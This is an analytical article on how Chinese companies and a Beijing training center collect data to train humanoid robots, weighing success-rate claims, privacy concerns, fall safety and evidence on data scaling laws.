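Much of the work takes place in Suqian, the eastern Chinese hometown of JD.com's founder. Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026) reports that the company has run a training ground there since October 2025. The city also has a "data collection neighborhood," where the company pays residents to film their chores. Workers at a home for the elderly and on a kiwifruit farm wear head cameras. Rest of World reports that JD.com eventually wants to involve 100,000 employees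 and 500,000 other people.

At its projected 60,000 hours a year, phase two in Shijingshan would take 167 years to record 10 million hours. In August 2026, Sing Tao Daily reported a much higher output for the center, nearly 20 million records a year. At 36 seconds each, those records would total 200,000 hours a year, and reaching 10 million hours would still take 50 years. Comparing hours slightly understates the value of Shijingshan's data, because robot data includes commands and joint positions that video lacks.

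JD.com's target is quite realistic with enough people. If all 600,000 took part, each would have to record less than 17 hours. About 3,300 people could also meet it by filming six hours a day, 250 days a year. At 20 yuan an hour, wages would come to 200 million yuan, roughly the price of a few large training grounds, though equipment and processing would cost extra.

The result would be about 20 times the 500,000 hours of good data that Sing Tao Daily says exist worldwide. It would amount to more than 1,100 years of video, just over 1% of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap.

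The number of homes filmed may matter more than the number of hours. Gao Bo, a woman in her fifties in Shandong province, earns 20 yuan (about $3) an hour by filming herself doing housework for six hours a day. She told Rest of World that her apartment is now spotless. A robot probably learns less from someone repeatedly wiping a clean table than from someone cleaning a dirty one. In the EgoVerse experiments, once there was a moderate amount of data, recording in more places improved a model's predictions more than recording longer in the same places.

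#### Robots in people's homes

Some companies send robots into homes instead. X Square Robot, a Shenzhen company, sent a humanoid to Daniel Wang's apartment in Beijing, where it spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging shoes. A human housekeeper who came along did most of the work. Wang paid 149 yuan for the three hours, which can hardly cover the cost of a robot and a housekeeper, but the company also got data from a real home.

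In Beijing's Haidian district, trainers teach robots to wash cups, cook and make beds in two apartments that were meant for tenants. The Beijing municipal government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026) argues that simulations lack variety and that laboratories are too small to reproduce the complexity of real places. Two apartments don't add much variety, but the district plans to add offices and shops.

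### Who else is in the picture?

A head camera records whatever its wearer looks at, including relatives, letters and phone screens. Wang, who had ordered the robot himself, said he did not mind showing his home, but a visitor or a child in the next room has not made that choice. The problem is more serious in a home for the elderly, where the worker wears the camera but residents may be filmed while being washed or fed. Some of them may be unable to give meaningful consent.

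China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires consent to collect such information, and separate consent for sensitive information, which includes health data and anything about children under 14. Cao said JD.com's collection would strictly follow the law. Neither Yicai Global nor Rest of World reports whether the company blurs faces, how long it keeps the videos or whether people can have them deleted.

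JD.com also employs more than 50,000 cleaners, who visit nearly 10 million households a year. Cao said the company's many businesses gave it an advantage in collecting data, but it is unclear whether cleaners will wear cameras in customers' homes. If they do, the customers will have to agree as well as the cleaners.

Companies could protect people by storing only the positions of the hands and deleting the images, but a robot's control policy needs images to learn where objects such as cups are. Blurring faces is a compromise, though family photographs or the view from a window can still identify a home. Shijingshan's new trading platform is meant to make it easier to sell the data abroad, but such sales require another separate consent if the recordings contain personal information.

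The rebuilt phase one avoids most of these problems because it films its own staff in a studio. But it gives up the main advantage of recording people, which is that they can be recorded anywhere.

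## What the trained robots can do by December 2026

The strongest claim about the center's robots comes from the Shijingshan District government, which said in October 2025, when phase two was new, that Leju's Kuavo robots returned empty boxes to storage, sorted materials, weighed goods and packed products with a success rate of over 95%. It also said the robots had mastered more than 20 atomic skills and could do carrying, inspection, guidance and delivery work.

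The district did not publish the number of attempts, the name of the tester, or its definitions of success and "mastered". The 95% success rate appears in a sentence about robots learning with virtual-reality and motion-capture equipment, so trainers could have been steering the robots. A trainer can correct a bad grasp as it happens, so in that case the rate would be weak evidence of what the robots can do alone.

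Leju's own test results are another reason for caution. In 2026 the company's control model, which it had fine-tuned separately for each task, succeeded in an average of 48.3% of attempts at 25 tasks, most of them factory work. The model may have done much better on the easiest tasks. Perhaps the four jobs in Shijingshan were also easy, with the same few boxes in nearly the same places every time.

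### Nineteen out of 20

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a robot succeeded 19 times in a test of 20 attempts at the center, a rate of 95%. A robot with a true success rate of 90% would do at least that well in 39% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 76% would do so in 3%.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a range of plausible true rates. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is

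(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. At that level, about 95 of every 100 ranges calculated this way contain the true rate. (This 95% has nothing to do with the robots' success rate.)

| Result | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| 190 of 200 | 91% to 97% |
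| 1,900 of 2,000 | 94% to 96% |

A robot at the bottom of the first range fails about one time in four and one at the top about one time in 100, so a factory manager would treat them very differently.

The formula also works only if nobody selected the result because it was good. The center has 16 settings, and the district gave a success rate for only four jobs. If a robot with a true rate of 85% made 20 attempts at each of 16 jobs, it would score 95% or more on about three of them by luck. There is no evidence that the center picked its best results, but publishing all of them would show whether it did.

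### Ten steps in a row

It also matters whether the 95% applies to a whole job or to one step. If every step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, a job of k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ. For ten steps at 95% each, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the robot would finish only 60% of its jobs. To finish 90% of them, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each step. A robot with 20 well-learned atomic skills may therefore still be bad at long tasks.

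If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 99.75% and the rate for the whole job to about 98%. But the robot has to notice that it failed, and the object has to be intact and within reach, so it can retry after missing a box but not after dropping a glass.

Even a 95% success rate for a whole job is low for a factory. At that rate, a robot that moves 60 boxes an hour would fail three times an hour, and a person would have to stay nearby to fix each failure. In the Beijing government's example, a robot that plugs in battery connectors must succeed at least 99% of the time.

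### Work at FAW Hongqi

Hou reports that the first group of robots trained in Shijingshan has started factory work, and that Leju won China's first public tender for humanoids in the car industry. The customer was Hongqi, the luxury brand of the state-owned carmaker FAW. The robots move boxes of different sizes, colors and weights, and they sort parts of different shapes. They cannot yet tighten precision screws, a job that senior technicians do.

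A contract with a state-owned company is better evidence than a success rate without a test report, because the customer can see the robots at work. But it is weaker evidence than a private company's order, because the government is pressing state-owned companies to try humanoids.

Wang Qiang of Leju told Hou that robots in real workplaces are about 70% as efficient as a skilled worker. This figure often appears next to the FAW contract, but Wang did not say it came from there. He probably meant output per hour, but it is unclear whether he counted dropped boxes, charging time or the minutes when a person had to help.

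FAW does not appear to have published its own figure, and Leju has a financial interest in good results. A listing document from Orient Securities shows that Leju was applying to list its shares in Shenzhen in May 2026.

The number of robots at FAW is also unpublished. The industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reported in April that Leju Robotics' humanoids were in routine use on an FAW production line and in a warehouse of the logistics company Hichain. Leju says only that it is "exploring" large-scale uses with the two companies on its own website. Both could be true if a handful of robots work at these sites every day.

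FAW may not always be a customer. Gasgoo's *WRC 2026* reports that the FAW subsidiary FAW Die & Technology showed its own full-size two-legged humanoids at the 2026 World Robot Conference.

### When a slower robot produces more

Wang argues that the robots are useful despite their lower efficiency because they can work around the clock. If a robot produces a share r of a worker's hourly output and runs for h hours a day, it outproduces one eight-hour shift when

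r × h > 8

A robot that runs 20 hours a day, with four hours for charging and repairs, therefore needs an efficiency of more than 40%.

| Efficiency | Hours needed to match one shift | Output in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 1 shift |
| 50% | 16 | 1.25 shifts |
| 70% | 11.4 | 1.75 shifts |

This works best for jobs that do not have to keep pace with anything else, such as sorting parts overnight for the next morning. On an assembly line, a station that runs at 70% speed slows every station after it, and the robot cannot make up the difference at night unless the rest of the line runs too. A factory that already staffs three shifts also gains less, because the robot would replace fewer than two of the three workers.

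Failures reduce the gain further. Suppose a worker moves 100 boxes an hour and a robot attempts 70. In 20 hours the robot attempts 1,400 boxes, which would take the worker 14 hours. If 5% of the attempts fail and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, the repairs take 2 hours and 20 minutes. If 20% fail, the repairs take more than nine hours, about two-thirds of the 14 hours the robot was supposed to save.

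MERICS cites a Guotai Securities calculation that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at a price of 160,000 yuan, twice the 80,000 yuan a worker costs per year. This assumes that one robot replaces one worker and has to pay for itself within two years. At the average Chinese price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, a robot that did the work of 1.75 shifts would save 140,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in about two to three and a half years. At 50% efficiency, it would take three to five years. The costs of electricity, maintenance and people to fix the robot's mistakes would lengthen both estimates.

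### Humanoids in other Chinese factories

Zhu Kai, the Shijingshan center's general manager, told The Standard that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical tasks on a production line. That would be fewer than 1,150 robots.

Zhu does not define "practical task" or explain where the 5% comes from. The figure also somewhat understates the robots' ability. Many buyers wanted them for research, entertainment or training grounds, so the success rate among robots bought for factories must be higher. Zhu blames the low share largely on a shortage of the kind of real-world data the center produces.

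The often-repeated estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people comes from a robot maker, UBTech. MERICS's long report on embodied AI quotes the company's founder. A shorter MERICS comment, *UBTech*, traces the figure to January 2026, when the company said its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers. The figure is therefore an upper limit for one company's robot. It is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to understate what its product can do.

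Leju and UBTech may have measured different jobs, so their figures of 70% and 50% do not show that Kuavo is the better robot. A robot that is 70% as fast at moving boxes could be far slower at fitting small parts. According to MERICS, Chinese humanoids still struggle with jobs such as assembling cables, and most work in small trials of a single task.

Some companies give output figures instead. In July 2025, four AgiBot robots at a plant in Mianyang sorted more than 800 boxes in three hours, or about one box every 54 seconds per robot. *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant* (Qiao, 2025) reports early signs that each robot could replace up to two workers. A robot running 20 hours a day would have to be 80% as efficient as a person to match two eight-hour shifts.

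CGTN (2026) reported in April that four humanoids at a device factory in Nanchang took about 18 seconds per cycle and produced roughly 300 units an hour. At that speed, one robot would complete 200 cycles an hour and four would complete 800, so the figures are consistent only if the robots spent much of their time waiting or several robots had to handle each unit.

Xiaomi's figures are more useful because they show progress on one job, loading self-tapping nuts at a workstation in the company's car factory. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that a humanoid's success rate at this job rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months. People succeed about 99% of the time. On two newer jobs, sorting side panels and folding parts bins, the robot succeeded 90% of the time. Removing most of a working robot's remaining failures can apparently take months.

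### The best results elsewhere

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. It controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

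The 96% figure is missing some of the same details as the 95% figure from Shijingshan. DeepMind did not publish the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. It is also unclear whether an attempt covered one bracket or a full container. If it covered one bracket, a container of ten would be completely right only 66% of the time. But DeepMind does name the task, the robot and the factories, and makes clear that the robot worked without a person steering it.

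DeepMind also published results for individual tasks outside the factory, including some on which the model often fails. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
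| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

#### Language models as robot drivers

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 by writing and running code. Each model had five practice rounds per task and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, always in a new room with different lighting and layout.

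OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor in all ten attempts, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. In the housework tasks, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

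The results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. That gap is too large to be luck over 480 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to spread out a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by other models.

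Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed only for robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

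The table compares the main results:

| Robot and task | Success rate | Published attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kuavo, four handling jobs in Shijingshan | over 95% | none |
| Xiaomi humanoid, loading nuts | 98% | none in TechNode's report |
| Apollo 2, sorting brackets | 96% | none |
| Kuavo, 25 tasks in Leju's own test | 48.3% | 375 |
| Two-armed robots with GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 tasks | 41.2% | 480 |
| Simulated G1 with GPT-6.2 Astra, ten tasks | 61% | 100 |

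All the rates above 90% are reported without the number of attempts, and all the rates reported with it are below 65%. The high figures may still be true, because factories choose simple jobs and keep everything in its place, whereas benchmark designers choose a range of tasks and change the surroundings to see where models fail. The center's 95% is therefore believable for a few narrow jobs, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from a Kuavo in an unfamiliar workplace.

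### Why homes are harder

Homes vary more than factories, where every box can be put on the same shelf, at the same height and under the same lights. Furniture differs from one home to the next, and the people living there keep moving things. Chang Ning, who works on robot simulation at a company in Shanghai, told Hou that floors alone are a problem, because a robot may walk from carpet to wood to tile, each with a different amount of friction.

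Many household objects are also soft. A metal bracket keeps its shape when a robot picks it up, but trousers can lie in many ways, and each pull changes what the robot must do next. In DeepMind's tests, the same model succeeded 96% of the time at sorting brackets and 40% of the time at folding trousers.

Housework is also made up of many small jobs. If a robot did 30 of them a day with a 95% success rate on each, it would fail one or two times a day, with no technician nearby. Dropping a pan of hot soup is also more dangerous than dropping a box in a warehouse, which is usually harmless. The robot also has to fit in the home, and Yang Ning, who tried a cleaning service in Beijing, told Chan that its robot was "a bit too big" for a small one.

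In March 2026, Chang predicted that more specialized robots would be working in factories, hospitals and hotels within one or two years, but that a robot housekeeper might take 10 to 20. The forecast came before the rapid progress of the autumn, so it could be too pessimistic about folding and cleaning. But better handling skills would not stop a heavy machine from falling over.

#### When a robot falls

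Chang warns that humanoids can weigh more than 100 kilograms and would injure a person or pet they fell on. The Kuavo 4 Pro weighs 55 kilograms, and Amazing Shenzhen (2026) gives 63.5 kilograms for a taller version, so both weigh as much as many adults and have much harder bodies.

A rough calculation shows the danger. If a robot tips over like a stiff pole with its weight spread evenly, its head hits the floor at a speed of

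v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared, and L is the robot's height. For a 1.66-meter Kuavo, v is about 7 meters a second, or 25 kilometers an hour. A heavier robot of the same height falls just as fast but with more energy. The Kuavo would have a little over half the energy of a 100-kilogram robot, which could still seriously injure a toddler. A real robot might bend its knees or put out its arms to soften the fall, but then its arms could hit someone.

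The usual emergency stop does not help much here. Cutting the power to an industrial arm bolted to the floor makes it fairly safe, because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. Factories can keep people out of the robot's way with fences or marked zones, but a family cannot do that in its kitchen.

DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts a robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. This increased the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people, according to 智东西. Without the original rates, we can't tell how often the robot still does something unsafe. Keeping an arm from hitting a person is also a different problem from staying upright on a wet floor.

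A wide, heavy wheeled base makes a fall much less likely, and some Kuavos already have wheels. But a wheeled robot cannot climb stairs, and it may have trouble getting between the furniture in a small apartment.

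## Does more data make a more capable robot?

The Shijingshan center is a bet that robots will improve with data as predictably as language models did. Language models' errors fell along a smooth curve as developers used more text, bigger networks and more computing power, so a company could estimate how good its next model would be before paying for it. If robots follow a similar curve, Leju can estimate how many more recordings it needs; otherwise, another million recordings may improve the robots very little.

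Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea that more data will make robots more capable was not "a super-crazy idea" but "just very unproven." Song and colleagues see no scaling law for robots as reliable as those for language and images. Experiments in 2026 support the idea better than these comments suggest, but the value of a recording depends heavily on its contents.

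### What ten times the data buys

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grows. A common form is

E = β / D^α

where E is the error or failure rate, D is the amount of data, β sets the starting level and α sets how fast the error falls. Ten times as much data divides the error by 10^α.

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole. They varied the number of demonstrations and the gap between the peg and the hole, and the failure rate closely followed this formula. The table shows what their values of α would mean for a robot that initially fails half the time.

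| Gap | α | Failure rate with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 10% | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 13% | 3.3 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 22% | 7 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 32% | 38 times |

A second tenfold increase would bring the failure rate below 2% with the widest gap, but only to about 20% with the narrowest.

For even tighter fits, more data may not help at all. Xu and colleagues describe the number of demonstrations, N, that a robot needs for a given success rate as

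log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the gap, c is the smallest gap the system can ever manage, and m and n are constants. As P approaches c, N grows without limit. For the peg, c was about 2.35 millimeters. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered it.

The exact values are uncertain because each combination of gap and data was tested with a single training run in simulation. But a factory that needs a robot to position a connector to within half a millimeter, as in the Beijing government's example, may gain more from a better sensor than from another year of recordings.

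### New places or more repetitions?

A team from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes tested three ways of enlarging a dataset: adding objects, adding places, and repeating the same task with the same objects. Their paper, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), describes more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots.

Collectors used hand-held grippers to pour water into a mug and to put a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each place. The team trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places, using different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested every policy in eight new places with new objects.

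Each doubling of the number of places improved the results, roughly as a scaling law predicts. Extra demonstrations in the same places helped until there were about 50 per place (400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32), then made little difference. In the largest dataset, which had 16 places with four objects each, the results hardly changed between 800 demonstrations and more than 6,400.

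The team then applied this method to folding towels and unplugging chargers. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough demonstrations for both tasks, 50 in each of 32 places. The towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of its attempts in new places and the charger policy in 90%.

Variety has diminishing returns too. The policy for the mouse scored 0.93 out of 1 with data from 32 places. The team's formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many. The tasks were fairly simple and each policy learned only one, so the experiment does not show how a robot might learn tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

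### Half a million hours

A year later, companies were working with far more data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, released by the robotics company Generalist in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Phase two in Shijingshan would need four and a half years to record that much at its projected rate. Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, so in six weeks it would record as much as the center projected for a year.

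The company pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the prediction error on all 16. It also raised the success rate in blind comparisons on real robots. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, but versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Leju's model has 6 billion parameters, so it may be big enough to benefit from a lot more data.

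Generalist fits its results with a formula of the same kind, L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where L is the prediction error and D_c is a constant. It does not publish α, so outsiders can't calculate how much ten times the data would reduce the error.

Generalist also says that the quality and variety of data matter more than the volume. This fits the experiment with bottles and mice, but the company's published evidence is weak. Generalist compares eight pretraining datasets without giving their sizes, and the prediction errors differ by less than 5% within each group of tasks.

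Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026. The company pretrained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data, and then used about one hour of robot data for each task. The table shows the model's success rates on three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
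| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps, because both come from the same kind of model. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because Generalist also used more computing power, changed its training methods and let the robots learn from experience. For the extra data alone to cut the average failure rate from 36% to 1%, α would have to be almost 6, eight times the highest value in the peg experiment.

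Researchers elsewhere found steadier gains. Wu and colleagues, who built the first LingBot-VLA, increased their two-armed robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the success rate was still rising at 20,000. In *EgoScale* (2026), from a team that includes Nvidia researchers, each doubling of human video between 1,000 and 20,000 hours reduced the prediction error by about the same amount. This pattern must eventually end because the error cannot fall below zero, but it showed no sign of ending by 20,000 hours.

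*UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar trend line for 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data. Adding human video helped only at about 1,000 hours or more. This is a point in favor of robot halls, although GEN-1 did well without any robot data in its pretraining.

Leju found with its own models that a lower prediction error does not always mean a better robot. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues chose not to rely on prediction errors, and neither did *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In the experiments for *EgoScale* and *UniWAM*, however, real robots improved as the error fell.

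### One hundred tasks in unfamiliar places

AgiBot ran the most useful experiment for judging whether more data makes a robot more capable, because it counted successes on real robots across many skills. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) trained four versions of a model on 300 to 30,000 hours of data. Each version attempted 100 tasks ten times on each of two robots, without fine-tuning and with rooms, lighting and objects that were new to the model. More than half of the training data came from one of the robots, G1-OP, and less than 2% from the other, G2-90D.

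| Hours of data | Success on G1-OP | Success on G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The improvement on G2-90D supports pooling data, since nearly all the recordings came from other sources. But 30,000 hours is half a year of phase two's projected output, and even G1-OP failed more than half the time.

If the odds of success keep growing at their average rate across the whole G1-OP column, a robot would need about 1.7 billion hours of data to succeed 95% of the time under these conditions. At the faster rate between the last two rows, it would need about 65 million hours. That range is too wide to plan a budget around the curve yet.

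The experiment may also understate the value of data. All four versions started with components that AgiBot had pretrained on 32,000 to 39,000 hours of data, so even the 300-hour version drew on far more than 300 hours. The team capped training time, which may have limited the performance of the version with the most data.

#### Wiping and sweeping

The amount of training data varied widely by skill. Wiping had 824 hours, and 77% of attempts succeeded. Sweeping, a similar movement, had only 65 hours, and 3% of attempts succeeded. Zippers had 16 hours, and all 240 attempts failed, across both robots and every amount of data.

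Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as many hours went with an increase of 1.94 in the logit of the success rate, p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A skill with a 10% success rate has a logit of −2.20. Adding 1.94 raises the logit to −0.26, or a 44% success rate. The same increase in logit raises a 50% success rate to 87%.

These gains are probably overstated. If they held for every skill, 100 times as much data would have raised AgiBot's 17.1% to about 91%, instead of 44.1%. One likely reason is that people record easy skills more often, so some of the apparent benefit of more data comes from those skills being easier.

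#### Labels for bad recordings

Physical Intelligence found a way to use recordings that other companies throw away. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on good demonstrations, clumsy ones, failures and attempts by earlier models. They gave the model labels for how long each attempt took, its quality from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, they ask the model for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

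Without these labels, the same data produced a worse model, and successful tasks per hour fell the most. The Beijing center's recordings of dropped cups could also be useful if labeled in this much detail.

### What 16 settings can teach

The center's 16 settings imitate different kinds of places. A robot can practice making a bed in the mock home but not in the mock car factory, so the center may have only one or two places to practice any particular household task. Zhu Kai counts more than 600 scenarios, but they probably share the same rooms.

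If 50 demonstrations per place are enough for a simple task, a robot that makes 320 recordings a day collects them in little more than an hour. After that, folding more towels on the same table mostly teaches the robot about that table, so thousands of repetitions there would be a poor way to prepare it for other people's homes.

Factories are different because a robot there may need to work at only one station. If the center copies that station accurately, the robot does not have to cope with new places, and repetition can make it more reliable. In the peg experiment, the failure rate kept falling with more demonstrations, although slowly for tight fits. Zhu's estimate that one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data is therefore reasonable for precise factory work.

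Changing the objects is an easy way to improve the data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, policies trained with eight objects in a single room scored above 0.8 with new objects in that room, and policies trained with 32 scored above 0.9. Using several objects in each place also helped policies cope with new places, but only when there were few training places, and the benefit almost disappeared with 16. The center has few places per task, so its trainers are right to keep changing objects such as cups.

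New lighting probably helps less, because the table height and the shelves in the background stay the same. The center's movable training cells could help more. If the staff rearranged the walls and furniture after every 50 demonstrations, one hall could imitate many kitchens, though they would still share the same floor and building.

The center could also choose rarer tasks. At 5,000 hours a month, it could record ten times AgiBot's 16 hours of zipper data in one working day, if its robots can work a zipper under a trainer's control. Another day of sorting boxes would probably add much less to what robots can already do.

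### Does the data need touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that companies were collecting the wrong data. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

Brooks's argument starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In all three, he says, engineers had already worked out how to capture the signal so that people could understand it later and elsewhere. Telephone engineers, for example, had found out which parts of a voice a listener needs. No such technology exists for recording what a hand feels and playing it back to someone else, so developers don't know which parts of touch a robot needs.

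People depend heavily on this missing touch information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that video and joint positions alone cannot teach dexterity, and calls it "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to match human workers any time soon.

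However, the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but her success suggests that eyesight can make up for some missing touch, although the task takes longer.

Robots have also done more without touch than Brooks's argument suggests. π0.7 takes camera images and the robot's joint positions as input, and its test robots have simple two-fingered grippers. According to Ai and colleagues, it can peel vegetables, make espresso and fold laundry. Brooks had pointed to a "humanoid robot Olympics" of 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do. Physical Intelligence has since tried some of its own "Robot Olympics" tasks, and π0.7 did nearly as well as specialized models on tasks such as turning a shirt inside out.

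Brooks is more convincing about the hardest tasks. Peeling vegetables and making espresso don't require a robot to pick one match out of a full box. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) also suggests that information about contact is valuable. Its policies take as input the physical contact the robot should make, rather than a written instruction, and they outperformed the older π0.5 in new scenes. Specifying contact is not the same as feeling an object, but the result shows that a policy with better information can sometimes outperform a larger general-purpose model.

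The objection applies to most of phase two, where trainers using ordinary controllers cannot feel what the robot is holding. It applies less to phase three, which records touch, though with far fewer sensors than a human hand has.

### Should robots go to work first?

Goldberg accepts that general-purpose models will eventually be the best approach, but doubts that the public and investors will wait while people guide robots through handling millions of towels. Goldberg's alternative is "good old-fashioned engineering." Engineers divide a job into parts, such as finding a package, planning a path and controlling the arm, test each part separately, and add learning where it helps. Once the robot is reliable enough to sell, its daily work produces data as a by-product.

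Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. A person steps in when they drop a package, which happens a few times an hour. The company later used what the machines had learned from sorting to help them stack packages, a quite different skill. Goldberg also cites Waymo's driverless taxis, which collect data on every trip.

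Ambi's pace works out to five and a half years of data per calendar year, slightly less than the nearly seven projected for phase two. But Ambi's customers pay for the sorting, while someone has to pay the Beijing center's 200 trainers whether or not anybody buys the recordings.

This approach is limited because robots collect data only on jobs they can already do. A package-sorting robot collects data on millions of different packages but none on kitchens. Goldberg acknowledges this and expects robots to move gradually from one skill to related ones. That could take a long time for tasks involving soft objects such as laundry, where conventional engineering has made little progress and demonstrations have worked better.

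A company can use both data and engineering, though The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over the two. A training ground can teach a robot enough for a first job, where it can then collect more varied data. China's June 2026 action plan, which moves training into real workplaces, is close to Goldberg's proposal. But Goldberg wants robots to be reliable before they enter workplaces, and most humanoids are not.

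GEN-1 has also weakened the case for waiting. Eight months after Goldberg wrote, it reached 99% on its three tasks with about an hour of robot data for each, so conventional engineering may no longer be the only quick way to make a robot useful.

### Will simulation or practice replace demonstrations?

Trainers would matter much less if robots could learn mainly in simulation, but for handling objects that still looks some way off. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) names three obstacles: the persistent gap between simulation and reality, enormous computing costs, and the lack of common standards for data, software and hardware. In the RoboMIND 2.0 tests, simulated demonstrations helped as a supplement to real recordings.

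Practice on real robots is a stronger competitor to human demonstrations. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without the attempts recorded by earlier models, it succeeded less often and worked much more slowly. Some of those earlier models had improved through reinforcement learning, so π0.7 was learning partly from robots that had already surpassed their human teachers. Generalist also attributes part of GEN-1's speed to experience. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

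Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that reinforcement learning can scale up too. The team includes researchers from several universities, Amazon and Physical Intelligence.

A robot needs some initial skill before practice can help. Reinforcement learning can reward a robot's successes even if it succeeds only once in ten attempts, but it has nothing to reward if the robot fails every time, as AgiBot's robots did with zippers. Demonstrations are the most direct way to give a robot that initial skill, and π0.7 and GEN-1 both started with recordings of people's work.

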